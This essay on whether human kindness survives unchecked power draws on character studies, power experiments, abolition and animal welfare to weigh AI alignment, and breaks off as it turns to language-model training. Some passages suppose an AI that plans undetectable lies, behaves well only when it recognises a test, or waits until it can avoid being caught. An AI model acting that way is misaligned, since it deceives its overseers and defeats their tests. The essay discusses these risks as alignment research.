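More recent studies have found a similar pattern. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 between people's weekly averages for several trait-related experiences. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 58% of the variation in everyday agreeableness, and variation within each person accounted for the rest. However, people usually face much the same situations from one ordinary week to the next, so high correlations between weeks are mainly evidence of stability in Doris's sense.

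Funder expects the most talkative person at a party to also be the most talkative in a queue at a government office, while Fleeson doubts that the most talkative people at a party will be the most talkative in a seminar. With correlations of 0.3 or 0.4, Fleeson is right about any one party and seminar. Funder's claim is more plausible for averages over many parties and queues.

Moral behaviour seems to be at least as stable as talkativeness. *Moral Character* describes a study by Meindl and colleagues (2015) in which students reported for nine days how honest, compassionate and fair they were being. Correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.74 between single moments on the same day, and from 0.66 to 0.97 between averages for the two halves of the study. These are well above Hartshorne and May's 0.20, but the students were rating themselves, and someone who likes to think she is fair will probably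 report being fair however she acted.

Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, avoided this problem by recording people. Their 186 participants spent one or two weekends wearing a device that recorded for less than a minute every few minutes. Assistants went through 19,063 clips with audible speech and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as showing sympathy, offering help and blaming someone. People differed a great deal. On average they expressed gratitude in 3.2% of their clips, but one woman did so in 17.5% of hers and 16 people did so in none.

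One group of 73 adults wore the device on two weekends about ten weeks apart. The average correlation between the weekends was 0.52 across the 14 moral behaviours. It was 0.45 for the use of articles, prepositions and similar words, which people are unlikely to adjust to make a good impression. The moral behaviours were therefore about as stable as the use of these words.

That average combines very different results. The correlation was 0.84 for apologising and 0.83 for helping, but only 0.05 for gratitude and 0.01 for bragging. The figure for helping may be inflated, because the assistants agreed poorly about what counted as help (reliability was only 0.27 in this group) and the same assistants coded both of a participant's weekends. An assistant with a generous idea of helping could have made someone look helpful twice. The assistants agreed much better about affection, apologies and gratitude.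 Of these, apologies and affection (0.58) were fairly stable, but gratitude was not.

Bollich and colleagues point out that a sound recorder can't detect silent cheating and is very unlikely to catch anything as rare as heroism. They also didn't strictly test consistency across situations, so someone who sounded kind on two weekends may have spent both with people she likes.

### Values over several years

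Ten weeks is too short to show whether care is robust over years. Psychologists mostly study that by giving the same people questionnaires about their values several years apart. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times over eight years. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores, averaged across ten values, was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on a value would, on average, score about 0.7 standard deviations above average four years later.

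These correlations measure whether people keep their rank, not whether their own scores change. Suppose three friends rate the importance of helping others at 6, 5 and 4, and ten years later they rate it at 4, 3 and 2. The correlation is a perfect 1, although all three now care less. A correlation can also be low when people behave consistently well. If nearly all children are honest on nearly every test, small accidents will determine their ranks.

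Over the eight-year study, participants on average came to place more importance on self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of other people and of nature), conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and power, and less on achievement. For an engineer who wants an AI to remain caring, how caring the system is matters more than how it ranks against others, since two kind systems could swap ranks without harm.

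Average levels also seem to change in somewhat encouraging ways in older samples. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that adults' ranks on these values were nearly as stable over three years as their ranks on personality traits, while their average levels of self-interest and materialism fell. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Taciano Milfont and colleagues, 2016), another three-year study, also examines rank and average level separately.

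Teenagers' values are less settled than adults'. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18. On average, they came to care more about dominating others and about nature. The correlations between their scores at the start and end of the three years ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules.

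Vecchione and colleagues also compared how each student ranked all their values at different times. The average correlation was 0.66, but only 0.45 for the part of the ranking that was distinctive to the student. So some of the apparent stability comes from priorities that most students share. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 that people in many countries tend to rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. If this shared ranking lasts, most people can remain broadly well disposed to others while their more personal priorities change.

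All of these studies measure what people say is important to them. Someone could rate helping others as very important for eight years and still hurry past a man slumped in a doorway. Most participants also presumably lived fairly ordinary lives, so the studies don't show how well values survive a drastic change of circumstances.

### One choice that matters more than the rest

For many purposes, it is most useful to know how a person behaves on average. Funder gives the example of choosing a roommate, where how the person will act in general matters more than what they will do at a particular moment. The average is less useful when a single act could do great harm. Suppose a bookkeeper has handled 10,000 small payments honestly, and then finds that he could empty the company's pension fund without anybody noticing. If he takes the money, he will still have been honest 99.99% of the time,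 but the pensioners will have lost their savings.

Averaging a person's conduct lets good acts make up for bad ones, but it isn't clear how many honest payments could make up for stealing a pension fund. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) say that any measure of overall goodness would need a common scale for comparing different kinds of good and bad conduct, which they consider a major difficulty. A very powerful AI that could do irreversible harm raises the same problem, because a single terrible act could outweigh everything else it had done.

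The bookkeeper's record is also poor evidence about what he will do with the pension fund. If he has a chance q of being dishonest on each occasion, the probability that he gets through n independent occasions without a lapse is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a man has probability q of stealing each time he handles a small payment, the chance that he handles n of them honestly in a row falls to about 5% when q is 3/n. After 10,000 honest payments, you can therefore be fairly confident that he steals from fewer than 3 in 10,000 small payments. But honesty cost him very little in those cases. He has no record with pension funds, and another 10,000 small payments wouldn't give him one.

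This is a much smaller problem for AI developers. They can test an AI thousands of times on roughly the kind of choice a person might face once in a lifetime, without the AI remembering earlier tests. If it behaves well in a million independent trials, its failure rate on such choices is probably below 3 in a million. Psychologists have no evidence this direct about any person's high-stakes choices.

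But the trials need to differ in ways that matter. A million slightly different stories about a pension fund would mostly establish stability, and the developer also needs consistency. Even a failure rate of 3 in a million would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion such choices. The AI might also behave better because it recognises that a test is staged, much as the schoolchildren would probably have cheated less if they had known about the copied answers. The hardest situation to test is one in which nobody could stop the AI, because a fully realistic test would mean giving it that power.

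## People with unchecked power

A few people have had something close to the power that nobody could safely give an AI in a test. The critic of Turner and Pope's 2022 essay thought people are decent partly because they have roughly equal power. The critic expected someone who had total power from childhood to turn out badly, and one of the essay's defenders agreed.

The critic also suggested how equality might produce decency. A healthy, strong woman could support customs that favour the strong, but she may fall ill one day and need those customs to protect the weak. Suppose a rule that everyone matters equally costs her c in each year when she is strong and brings her b in each year when she is weak, and that she expects to be weak for a fraction q of her life. On selfish grounds alone, the rule is worth supporting if

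qb > (1 − q)c

If she expects to be weak one year in ten, b must be more than nine times c, which is plausible when b is the benefit of being nursed through an illness and c is a modest tax. For a ruler who is certain never to be weak, q is zero, so no benefit is large enough. The critic thought people who had adopted such a rule might extend it to others who had never been strong, but that how far they extended it could depend on accidents of history.

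People can also come to believe in a rule they first adopted for selfish reasons, and may keep following it when those reasons no longer apply.

### Pride and the chance of getting caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to argue both sides of whether the decency that comes from Approval Reward would survive in an AI far more powerful than the people around it.

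When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that he pictures this only because it might happen. A superintelligence could plan lies that had no realistic chance of discovery, so it would have no reason to picture getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it could also get far more by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

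The optimist replies that people want to look good even to judges who can't do anything to them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their favourite character compliments them. The pessimist also argues that imagined judges may stop influencing people without real ones to reinforce them, since people's behaviour goes badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

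The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as a leader who stayed fairly sane and humble. He isn't a very good example, because he had to win elections and attract foreign investors and so was never free of other people's judgement, as the optimist partly admits. His government also held an opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for 23 years.

A closer look at Byrnes's honesty gives the optimist a better argument. Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet he will readily contradict someone in public if he is sure he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he were driven only by fear of disapproval, he would worry more about the contradiction than the lie. He seems to care about being honest and correct, which is part of how he sees himself. This is a good argument that his motive is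 not just fear, but Byrnes has presumably spent his life among people who could catch him out, so it can't show how long his pride would last without them.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in a particular way. He hopes that pride in finding out the truth could develop that way. He says fear of getting caught is no substitute, because a ruthless AI with that fear would wait until it had a very good plan. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that ordinary training may encourage this kind of fear, because an AI that learns from scored behaviour may learn only that breaking a rule is penalised when somebody notices.

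### Giving students power over one another

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published an experiment in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Half of them could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, and the other half could only use persuasion. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. The other students had no alternative to persuasion, so this comparison mostly shows that people use whatever means of influence they have.

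Students with power rated their workers lower than students without power did, and were more likely to think the workers were making an effort because of things like pay. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for coffee, 35% of the students with power (about 5 of 14) said yes, compared with 79% of those without it (about 11 of 14). A manager who offers a raise for every improvement never finds out whether the worker would have tried hard anyway, so a low opinion of workers could develop without any malice. MacLellan's own version had only seven participants, too few to settle much. All four who had power offered raises, and one threatened to cut somebody's pay.

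Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published two experiments with real money in 2015. In the first, 162 Swiss students acted as leaders and anonymously decided what they and other students in the room would earn. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had an extra option to gain 150 while the follower lost 180, and some had three followers instead of one. About 39% of the leaders with one follower and no extra option enriched themselves at their follower's expense. The figure was about 60% with either more followers or the extra option, and 78% with both.

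In the second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader ought to do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them acted as leaders for fifteen rounds. The researchers randomly chose 72 leaders to receive two more followers after the fifth round and a still more selfish option after the tenth. Of the leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 44 of the 94 with little power kept rejecting it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with only 13 of the 67 with more power.

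Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a leader breaks the group's norm if

l > θ(p)

Here l is what he gains from each extra unit he takes, and θ is how much it bothers him to take a unit more than the norm allows. θ is assumed to fall as his power p grows. But a leader could behave worse because he stands to gain more, without any change in his conscience. If he minds breaking the norm about as much as he would mind losing 100 points, he will turn down 50 points and accept 150. Extra followers also made selfishness easier to excuse, because three people shared the loss of 60 points and each lost only 20. A little anonymous power was enough for many students to break their own rule, as 50 of the 94 leaders with little power did.

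### Who misuses power

Power doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Bendahan and colleagues found that it had the worst effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suspected that narcissism linked testosterone to this effect, and reported that gaining power increased people's sense of entitlement if their testosterone was already high. *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis (2014), also notes that the consequences of power are not always predictably bad.

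DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) report the most hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?*. They measured moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair and so on is to people's sense of themselves. In a laboratory experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pot. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

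If this is right, power makes caring people more caring, which would support optimism about AI. But the laboratory evidence depends on power priming, in which people who have no actual power recall having some so that they feel powerful. Priming has a poor replication record. In a well-known 2006 paper, people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, as if they had stopped considering other people's point of view. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated part of that work with students at about twenty universities and found practically no effect.

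In a field experiment described on a London School of Economics blog, 108 managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful on five of ten workdays. The results were largely in line with the view that power corrupts, but this experiment, too, changed only how the managers felt, since they had the same authority on all ten days. The experiments with real payouts are better evidence, and they are less encouraging about character. In those by Bendahan and colleagues, more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

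### Why rulers behave badly

Students who divide a few dollars are a long way from dictators. When rulers behave badly, power may have changed them. But ruthless people may also be more likely to seek power and win it, or power may reveal what somebody was like all along. Correlations can't separate these possibilities, as Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues point out in *Does power corrupt the mind?*

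Selection alone could explain a good deal. Suppose that 1 person in 100 lacks ordinary concern for others, and that such people are 20 times as likely as anyone else to end up in charge. The share of rulers who lack concern would then be

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six, even if power never changed anybody.

Hereditary rulers are useful cases because they didn't have to fight for their position. Ivan the Terrible became grand prince of Moscow at three, but by his own account the nobles who governed for him neglected and humiliated him, so he grew up with a title and very little power. The critic's example is someone who has total power from childhood, and it is hard to find anyone who fits that description exactly.

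Leopold II of Belgium allows a better comparison, because he ruled two countries from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he was a constitutional king, and during his reign parliament restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. The Congo was his personal possession. His agents there took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough wild rubber, and the deaths under his rule probably ran into the millions. Because he ruled both countries at the same time, a change in his character can't explain the difference. He may have cared about Belgians and not about the Congolese, whose country he never visited. But Belgian workers also had strikes, newspapers and eventually votes, so their treatment didn't depend on whether he cared about them.

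The implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. If power changes people through what they learn once they have it, an AI that kept learning might stop caring in the same way, but one with frozen weights might not. If ruthless people mostly fight their way to the top, bad rulers are weaker evidence about an AI whose makers give it power, though competition between AIs for power would again favour ruthless ones. The most awkward possibility for developers is that power reveals what people were already like, because then years of good behaviour by a weak AI would be little evidence of how it would treat people once it had power. The experiments with random assignment show that selection isn't the full explanation, but they can't determine whether power changes people or reveals them.

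Even a selfish ruler may have reasons to hold back. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this old point to an AI that is much stronger than people and cares nothing for them. If it has rivals, people can flee to one of them. If people are trapped, taking too much still leaves less to take later. For example, if people produce in proportion to the share they keep, a ruler who takes a share t receives

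t(1 − t)

which is largest when t is one half. In the bleakest case, where the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people could threaten to produce only enough to live on. Leopold's Congo is a bad precedent for that threat. Many people there did flee or refuse to collect rubber, and taking hostages was his agents' answer. The argument also protects people only while the AI needs something they produce.

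### Norms, courts and spilt milk

Leopold's rule over two countries suggests that a person's good conduct may depend less on their values than on their surroundings. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, makes a general case for this in *Alignment is social* (2025). She thinks people behave well because groups share judgements about what is acceptable and punish those who violate them. In hunter-gatherer camps, for example, everyone present when there is food gets to eat, but people who never contribute can face criticism or expulsion. Even bystanders punish, partly because others may punish them if they don't. She counts as institutions both courts and an office conversation about whether it was all right to leave the milk out.

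In the abstract of her talk at ICML, a large machine learning conference, Hadfield describes getting self-interested people to do good for others as the basic alignment problem of human societies. She therefore objects to training AI on a fixed list of preferences or principles. She wants AI that can join an unfamiliar group and work out its norms, much as a traveller can. Her laboratory is testing whether artificial agents do this better when they pay special attention to what others punish.

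An AI that could predict what people will punish might be polite and useful in ordinary circumstances. But a swindler needs the same skill, and an AI that predicted punishment perfectly would know when it would not be punished. Hadfield also proposes juries to oversee AI, which would help as long as the AI had to accept their verdicts.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) compares current AI training to a city that has policemen but no property rights or traffic laws, and proposes building AIs whose internal parts are worse off when they misbehave. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that norms and institutions make it "tolerably safe" to delegate tasks to people, and that AI systems lack these constraints. The paper is mostly about improving human supervision, but the point is also a problem for optimists,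 because most evidence of adult kindness comes from people who live under working institutions. Some of what looks like care may be the effect of neighbours, employers and the police.

It's hard to say how much good behavior depends on the threat of punishment, but not all of it does. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) claims that societies persist "because deviation is immediately punished", but plenty of deviation goes unpunished, and people often behave well anyway. When Milgram let participants choose the voltage, nearly all stopped short of the maximum, though nobody would have punished them for going on. In the Swiss experiment, nearly half of the leaders with little power kept to their own rule, although they were anonymous and lost money by doing so.

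Institutions also depend on dispositions people already have. A forum post on *endogenous alignment* observes that parents begin to reward and correct children at around the age of one, and this works because children already have instincts that make them teachable. Courts likewise depend on judges who refuse bribes they could safely take. Institutions probably make people whose care is weak and uneven behave fairly dependably, but a ruler who escapes them has only the care he already had to guide his conduct.

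### Outside familiar conditions

Every ruler in history has depended on other people. Dictators sleep, fall ill and need guards, and guards killed several Roman emperors. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone, so even the best and worst rulers only show how people behave with less unchecked power than pessimists worry a superintelligence could have.

In 2018 the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and that he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances. If an obedient AI suddenly gave them enormous power or put them in very strange situations, their values might no longer apply or might produce more or less random answers. He therefore urged AI designers not to start by assuming that humans are safe.

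A perfect copy of a kind person's values would include whatever flaws those values have in untested conditions, which is a problem for anyone who uses people as a model for AI. These flaws can matter even if the person never becomes cruel. Pope may well be right that a dog lover with great power wouldn't erase dogs from the future. But the dog lover could redesign them so that they were always content and never wanted to go outside. Her love of dogs developed around animals that she could feed, walk and take to the vet, so it may not help her decide whether to do that.

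## Abolition and the treatment of animals

Very few people rule a country unopposed, but millions share in power over others they never meet. Enslaved people in the Caribbean probably produced the sugar that an eighteenth-century Londoner put in his tea. Someone who buys a cheap chicken today helps pay for the way it was kept, which the chicken had no power to change. How whole societies use this power is also easier to document than a king's private conscience.

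### The price of ending the slave trade

According to SlaveVoyages (2008), which documents more than 36,000 slaving voyages between 1514 and 1866, ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa and landed about 10.7 million. The other 1.8 million, about one in seven of those taken, mostly died on the way. For much of that time, Europeans who thought about the trade at all saw it as morally no different from shipping wheat.

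British ships carried about half of the captives in the Atlantic slave trade in the years around 1800. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most of the empire, and Britain spent decades using its navy, treaties and bribes to stop other countries' traders. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mainly from disease, and that the effort cost Britain 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income a year in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

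Most of the 1.8% was business that Britain gave up. The lost slave trade cost 0.55% of national income a year and lost exports to the British West Indies another 0.54%, while ships, courts and diplomacy cost only 0.05%. Lost profit seems the right cost to count here, even if giving up the profits of wrongdoing isn't much of a sacrifice, because a powerful AI that left people alone would also mainly be giving up things it could have taken.

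The British public's willingness to pay had limits. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, which let in cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil, where slaves still grew it. When Parliament freed the slaves, it paid all £20 million of the compensation to their owners.

It is less clear how much of this was care. Material interest doesn't seem to explain it. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that principled opposition to the trade was the main reason for keeping them.

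Kaufmann and Pape, however, think the principle had more to do with England than with Africans. The movement's core was the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God punished nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why a country as just as England was suffering war and the threat of revolution, and blamed God's anger over Africa and the West Indies. Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established Church, which kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices. In Byrnes's terms, fear of God's disapproval is closer to Approval Reward than to Sympathy Reward.

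Sympathy for the enslaved was common too, but it achieved little by itself. Kaufmann and Pape say that most Britons had long considered slavery immoral, yet no significant group wanted to do anything about it before the early 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown discusses people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and carried on as before. Many of Milgram's participants were also upset but continued to obey.

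### Was abolition likely?

If abolition was bound to happen, ordinary human brains and enough time may be all it takes for care to spread to people with little power. If it was a fluke, it shows only that such care is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the fluke explanation. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they credit universal concern to the Christian belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing. That belief may have spread partly through missionaries who wanted to save distant strangers from Hell. They add that nobody knows whether a society can keep that concern for a century or two once the religion has faded. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us.

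Brown, a historian, objects in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that Christians built the slave societies of the Americas and that Christian theologians defended slavery for about 1,500 years. The Church of England itself owned two plantations in Barbados. He allows only that Christianity may have made opposition to slavery more likely in the very long run. This is a good correction, but it doesn't help the optimists. If universal concern needed Christianity, and even Christianity took some 1,700 years to produce a movement against slavery, then abolition depended on even more things going right.

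Brown thinks abolition had largely political causes. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, summarises Brown's argument that the American Revolution made slavery a live issue in Britain and left people open to reforming their empire. Evangelicals could use the cause to make piety fashionable, and Quakers to strengthen their identity as a denomination. The philosopher William MacAskill, who builds on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), points out that France abolished slavery in 1794 but Napoleon restored it eight years later. He also argues that abolition spread around the world in essentially a single wave, so there are no independent cases to compare.

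Luck also seems to have helped abolition pass in Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape count only about thirty members of the House of Commons who were firmly committed to abolition before 1807. It passed partly because conservatives wanted to look responsive to the public and found abolition less threatening than wider voting rights.

Economics used to be the main rival explanation. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline and free trade had become more attractive. Later historians found that the colonies were still very profitable. Sugar production in the slave economies reached a record in 1805, two years before Britain banned the slave trade. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Wyman-McCarthy says Williams's argument about free-market ideas has lasted better, and Brown thinks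 historians still need to study how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution.

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers the most hopeful explanation. He argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that human values have grown more liberal throughout history because liberalism is objectively correct. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* lists slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage among the issues on which Huemer thinks attitudes have moved in the same direction for millennia. If intelligent beings tend to discover moral truths and act on them, a superintelligence might do so too.

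The slave trade fits this trend badly. Boston University's *Slave Trade Tables* (2023) show that the number of captives rose in every quarter-century between 1651 and 1800, from about 490,000 in the first to 2 million in the last. That period includes the whole Enlightenment. The reforms on Huemer's list also influenced one another. Brown says that the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, so the two are not fully independent evidence of a trend.

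Slavery is also very old. The earliest surviving law code, from the Sumerian city of Ur in about 2100 BC, already has rules about slaves. Brown knows of no organised movement against slavery as such before the eighteenth century, although slaves themselves often rebelled and reformers sometimes attacked particular practices. That makes roughly 38 centuries without one. If every century had the same chance q of producing such a movement, the chance of waiting that long would be

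(1 − q)³⁸

which is only about 2% if q is one in ten. The centuries weren't all alike, of course. Eighteenth-century Britain had cheap printing and a parliament that people could petition, and in 1791 and 1792 about 390,000 of them signed petitions against the trade. But the long wait is strong evidence that ordinary human sympathy doesn't reliably end slavery by itself.

Enslaved people also helped bring about abolition themselves. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting abolition to moral change and leaving out revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas, and a large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped persuade Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano also wrote books that changed their readers'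 minds. Enslaved people were their owners' equals in everything except power. Farm animals cannot help themselves in these ways, so they depend almost entirely on whether people care.

### Eighty billion animals

According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten per person. Roughly nine in ten are chickens. The total leaves out fish, which people kill in far greater numbers.

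In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans described themselves as vegetarian and 1% as vegan. Even these figures may be too high, because self-described vegetarians often report eating some meat when surveys also ask what they have eaten recently.

Most meat eaters seem to wish animals well, up to a point. In 2018, about 63% of California voters supported a law that guaranteed hens, pigs and calves a minimum amount of space. Four years later, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive farming.

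Children rank humans above animals less strongly than adults do. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults chose one person over a hundred animals. The children often chose several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs over one person. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society to rank humans far above animals.

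This gives optimists some encouragement, because concern for much weaker beings appears early and without much teaching. But these children gave up nothing, and children are generally less generous when they have to give something up. Some may not even know that they eat animals. When Erin Hahn and colleagues (2021) asked American children aged four to seven where foods come from, about four in ten thought that bacon came from a plant. The study by Wilks and colleagues also suggests that people's concern can narrow as well as widen as they grow up.

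Adults differ a great deal in the size of their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they think matter. Daniel Crimston and colleagues (2016) asked people to place thirty entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and parts of nature, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes of concern or outside it entirely. People with wider circles said they were more willing to make sacrifices for those in them.

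People can narrow their moral concern when it becomes inconvenient. Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave participants either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef thought fewer animals deserved moral concern and gave cows a lower moral status. This fits Byrnes's worry that an AI could avoid the discomfort of sympathy by no longer counting people among those who matter.

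### Copying the caring minority

Optimists can reply that their argument doesn't require most people to be kind to chickens. One reader of Turner and Pope's 2022 essay, a vegan, pointed out that AI developers have to align one artificial mind with weaker beings, which should be much easier than aligning a whole civilisation. Like Turner and Pope, he wanted researchers to find out how people come to care about such beings. He suspected that his own concern came from something like parental instinct, because animals seemed to him as morally important as children. By Pope's way of counting, a trait found in one person in a hundred takes less than seven bits of selection to reach.

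The typical meat eater is also an unfair comparison for a well-trained AI. Nearly everyone in America grows up among adults who think eating animals is fine, and no sensible developer would teach an AI that harming people is fine. People raised in a culture that teaches against harming animals would be a better comparison. In a Pew Research Center survey of India published in 2021, 39% of all adults said they were vegetarian, as did 92% of Jains, whose religion forbids harming animals. These figures are weaker evidence of care than they look, because Indian vegetarianism also has a lot to do with ritual purity and caste, and someone can avoid meat without caring much about animals.

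Pessimists answer that you should expect the typical outcome unless you know what produces the exceptions. Two sisters can grow up in the same household and only one becomes a vegan, and no psychologist could have confidently predicted which. Someone who copied the human learning process without knowing why the sisters differed would probably get an AI that treated us as most people treat pigs. It wouldn't hate us, and it might support slightly better living conditions for us.

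A superintelligence might not be kind even if kindness took very little of its resources. Britain gave up nearly 2% of its income to suppress the slave trade. Yet about 95% of Americans eat meat, even though a diet of beans, grains and vegetables needn't cost any more in a rich country. They presumably enjoy the taste, and they don't care enough about the animals' interests to give it up.

The pessimists' reading seems better for now at predicting how an AI will turn out, because nobody can yet explain how the caring minority came to care. If researchers learned what caused it and could reproduce that cause, everyone else's behaviour would matter much less.

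They would still have to choose which part of the minority to copy, since people who care deeply about animals disagree about what is good for them. The legal scholar Gary Francione, for example, thinks people should stop breeding domesticated animals, even pets, so that eventually there would be none. His reasons are humane, but people in the position of those animals might not want to be cared for in a way that led to their own kind dying out.

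### What would ants want?

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores how hard this question gets in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He uses alignment in close to the strict sense, so the humans have to do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. He also assumes that the humans are properly motivated. Seven short memoirs by these humans then show different versions of the arrangement, none fully satisfactory.

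In Conitzer's story, the first humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters. They do this well but do nothing else, so they never learn about infectious disease, and when a disease strikes they watch the colonies collapse. Other humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them immediately. Sometimes they are too slow and an anteater eats many ants, which makes the humans genuinely sad. Conitzer stresses that the ants could never have foreseen this or even understood an explanation of it. In the usual stories about AI going wrong, by contrast, people can at least see afterwards what they should have asked for.

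Three of the memoirs describe safer humans with tighter restrictions. In one, the humans identify a deadly fungus in their spare time but still do only their traditional jobs. In another, they may only give the ants information, and the ants can understand where food is but not the theory of infection. In the third, they can do anything an ant would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the nest, but they can't develop an antifungal drug. In all three, ants die in large numbers because the restrictions that stop humans from creating anteater farms also stop them from providing medicine.

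The last two groups of humans can use everything they know. One treats the ant hill as sacred and won't change or move it. It fills other planets with laboratories to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. The other group sets up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer for the council to find, since an ant that could understand the choice would have to be a very different creature.

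The abolitionists had a far easier task, because enslaved people could tell them what they wanted. Even so, Kaufmann and Pape say that the Dissenters knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. They hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. Brown points out that later in the century European powers cited the fight against slavery to justify colonising Africa, as Leopold II did in the Congo.

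People could also talk to a superintelligence, and the gap between the two may never be as wide as the gap between people and ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind. With these, even the restricted arrangements might be tolerable, since people could understand most of the dangers and say what help they wanted. An outcome like the anteater farms would remain a risk wherever an AI had options that nobody had thought to rule out.

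Conitzer thinks that if an AI really were to us as we are to ants, a good deal would depend on whether there are objective moral facts, as Huemer believes. If there are, a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks what we would say if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

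## Language models trained on human text

Conitzer assumes that his humans want to serve the ants. Companies that make AI assistants have to train them to want to serve people, and they start with an enormous amount of human-written text. If the human result carries over to other kinds of mind, language models should be among the easiest cases, since they learn directly from us.

### How a network becomes an assistant

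Training begins with prediction. A neural network receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is

−ln p

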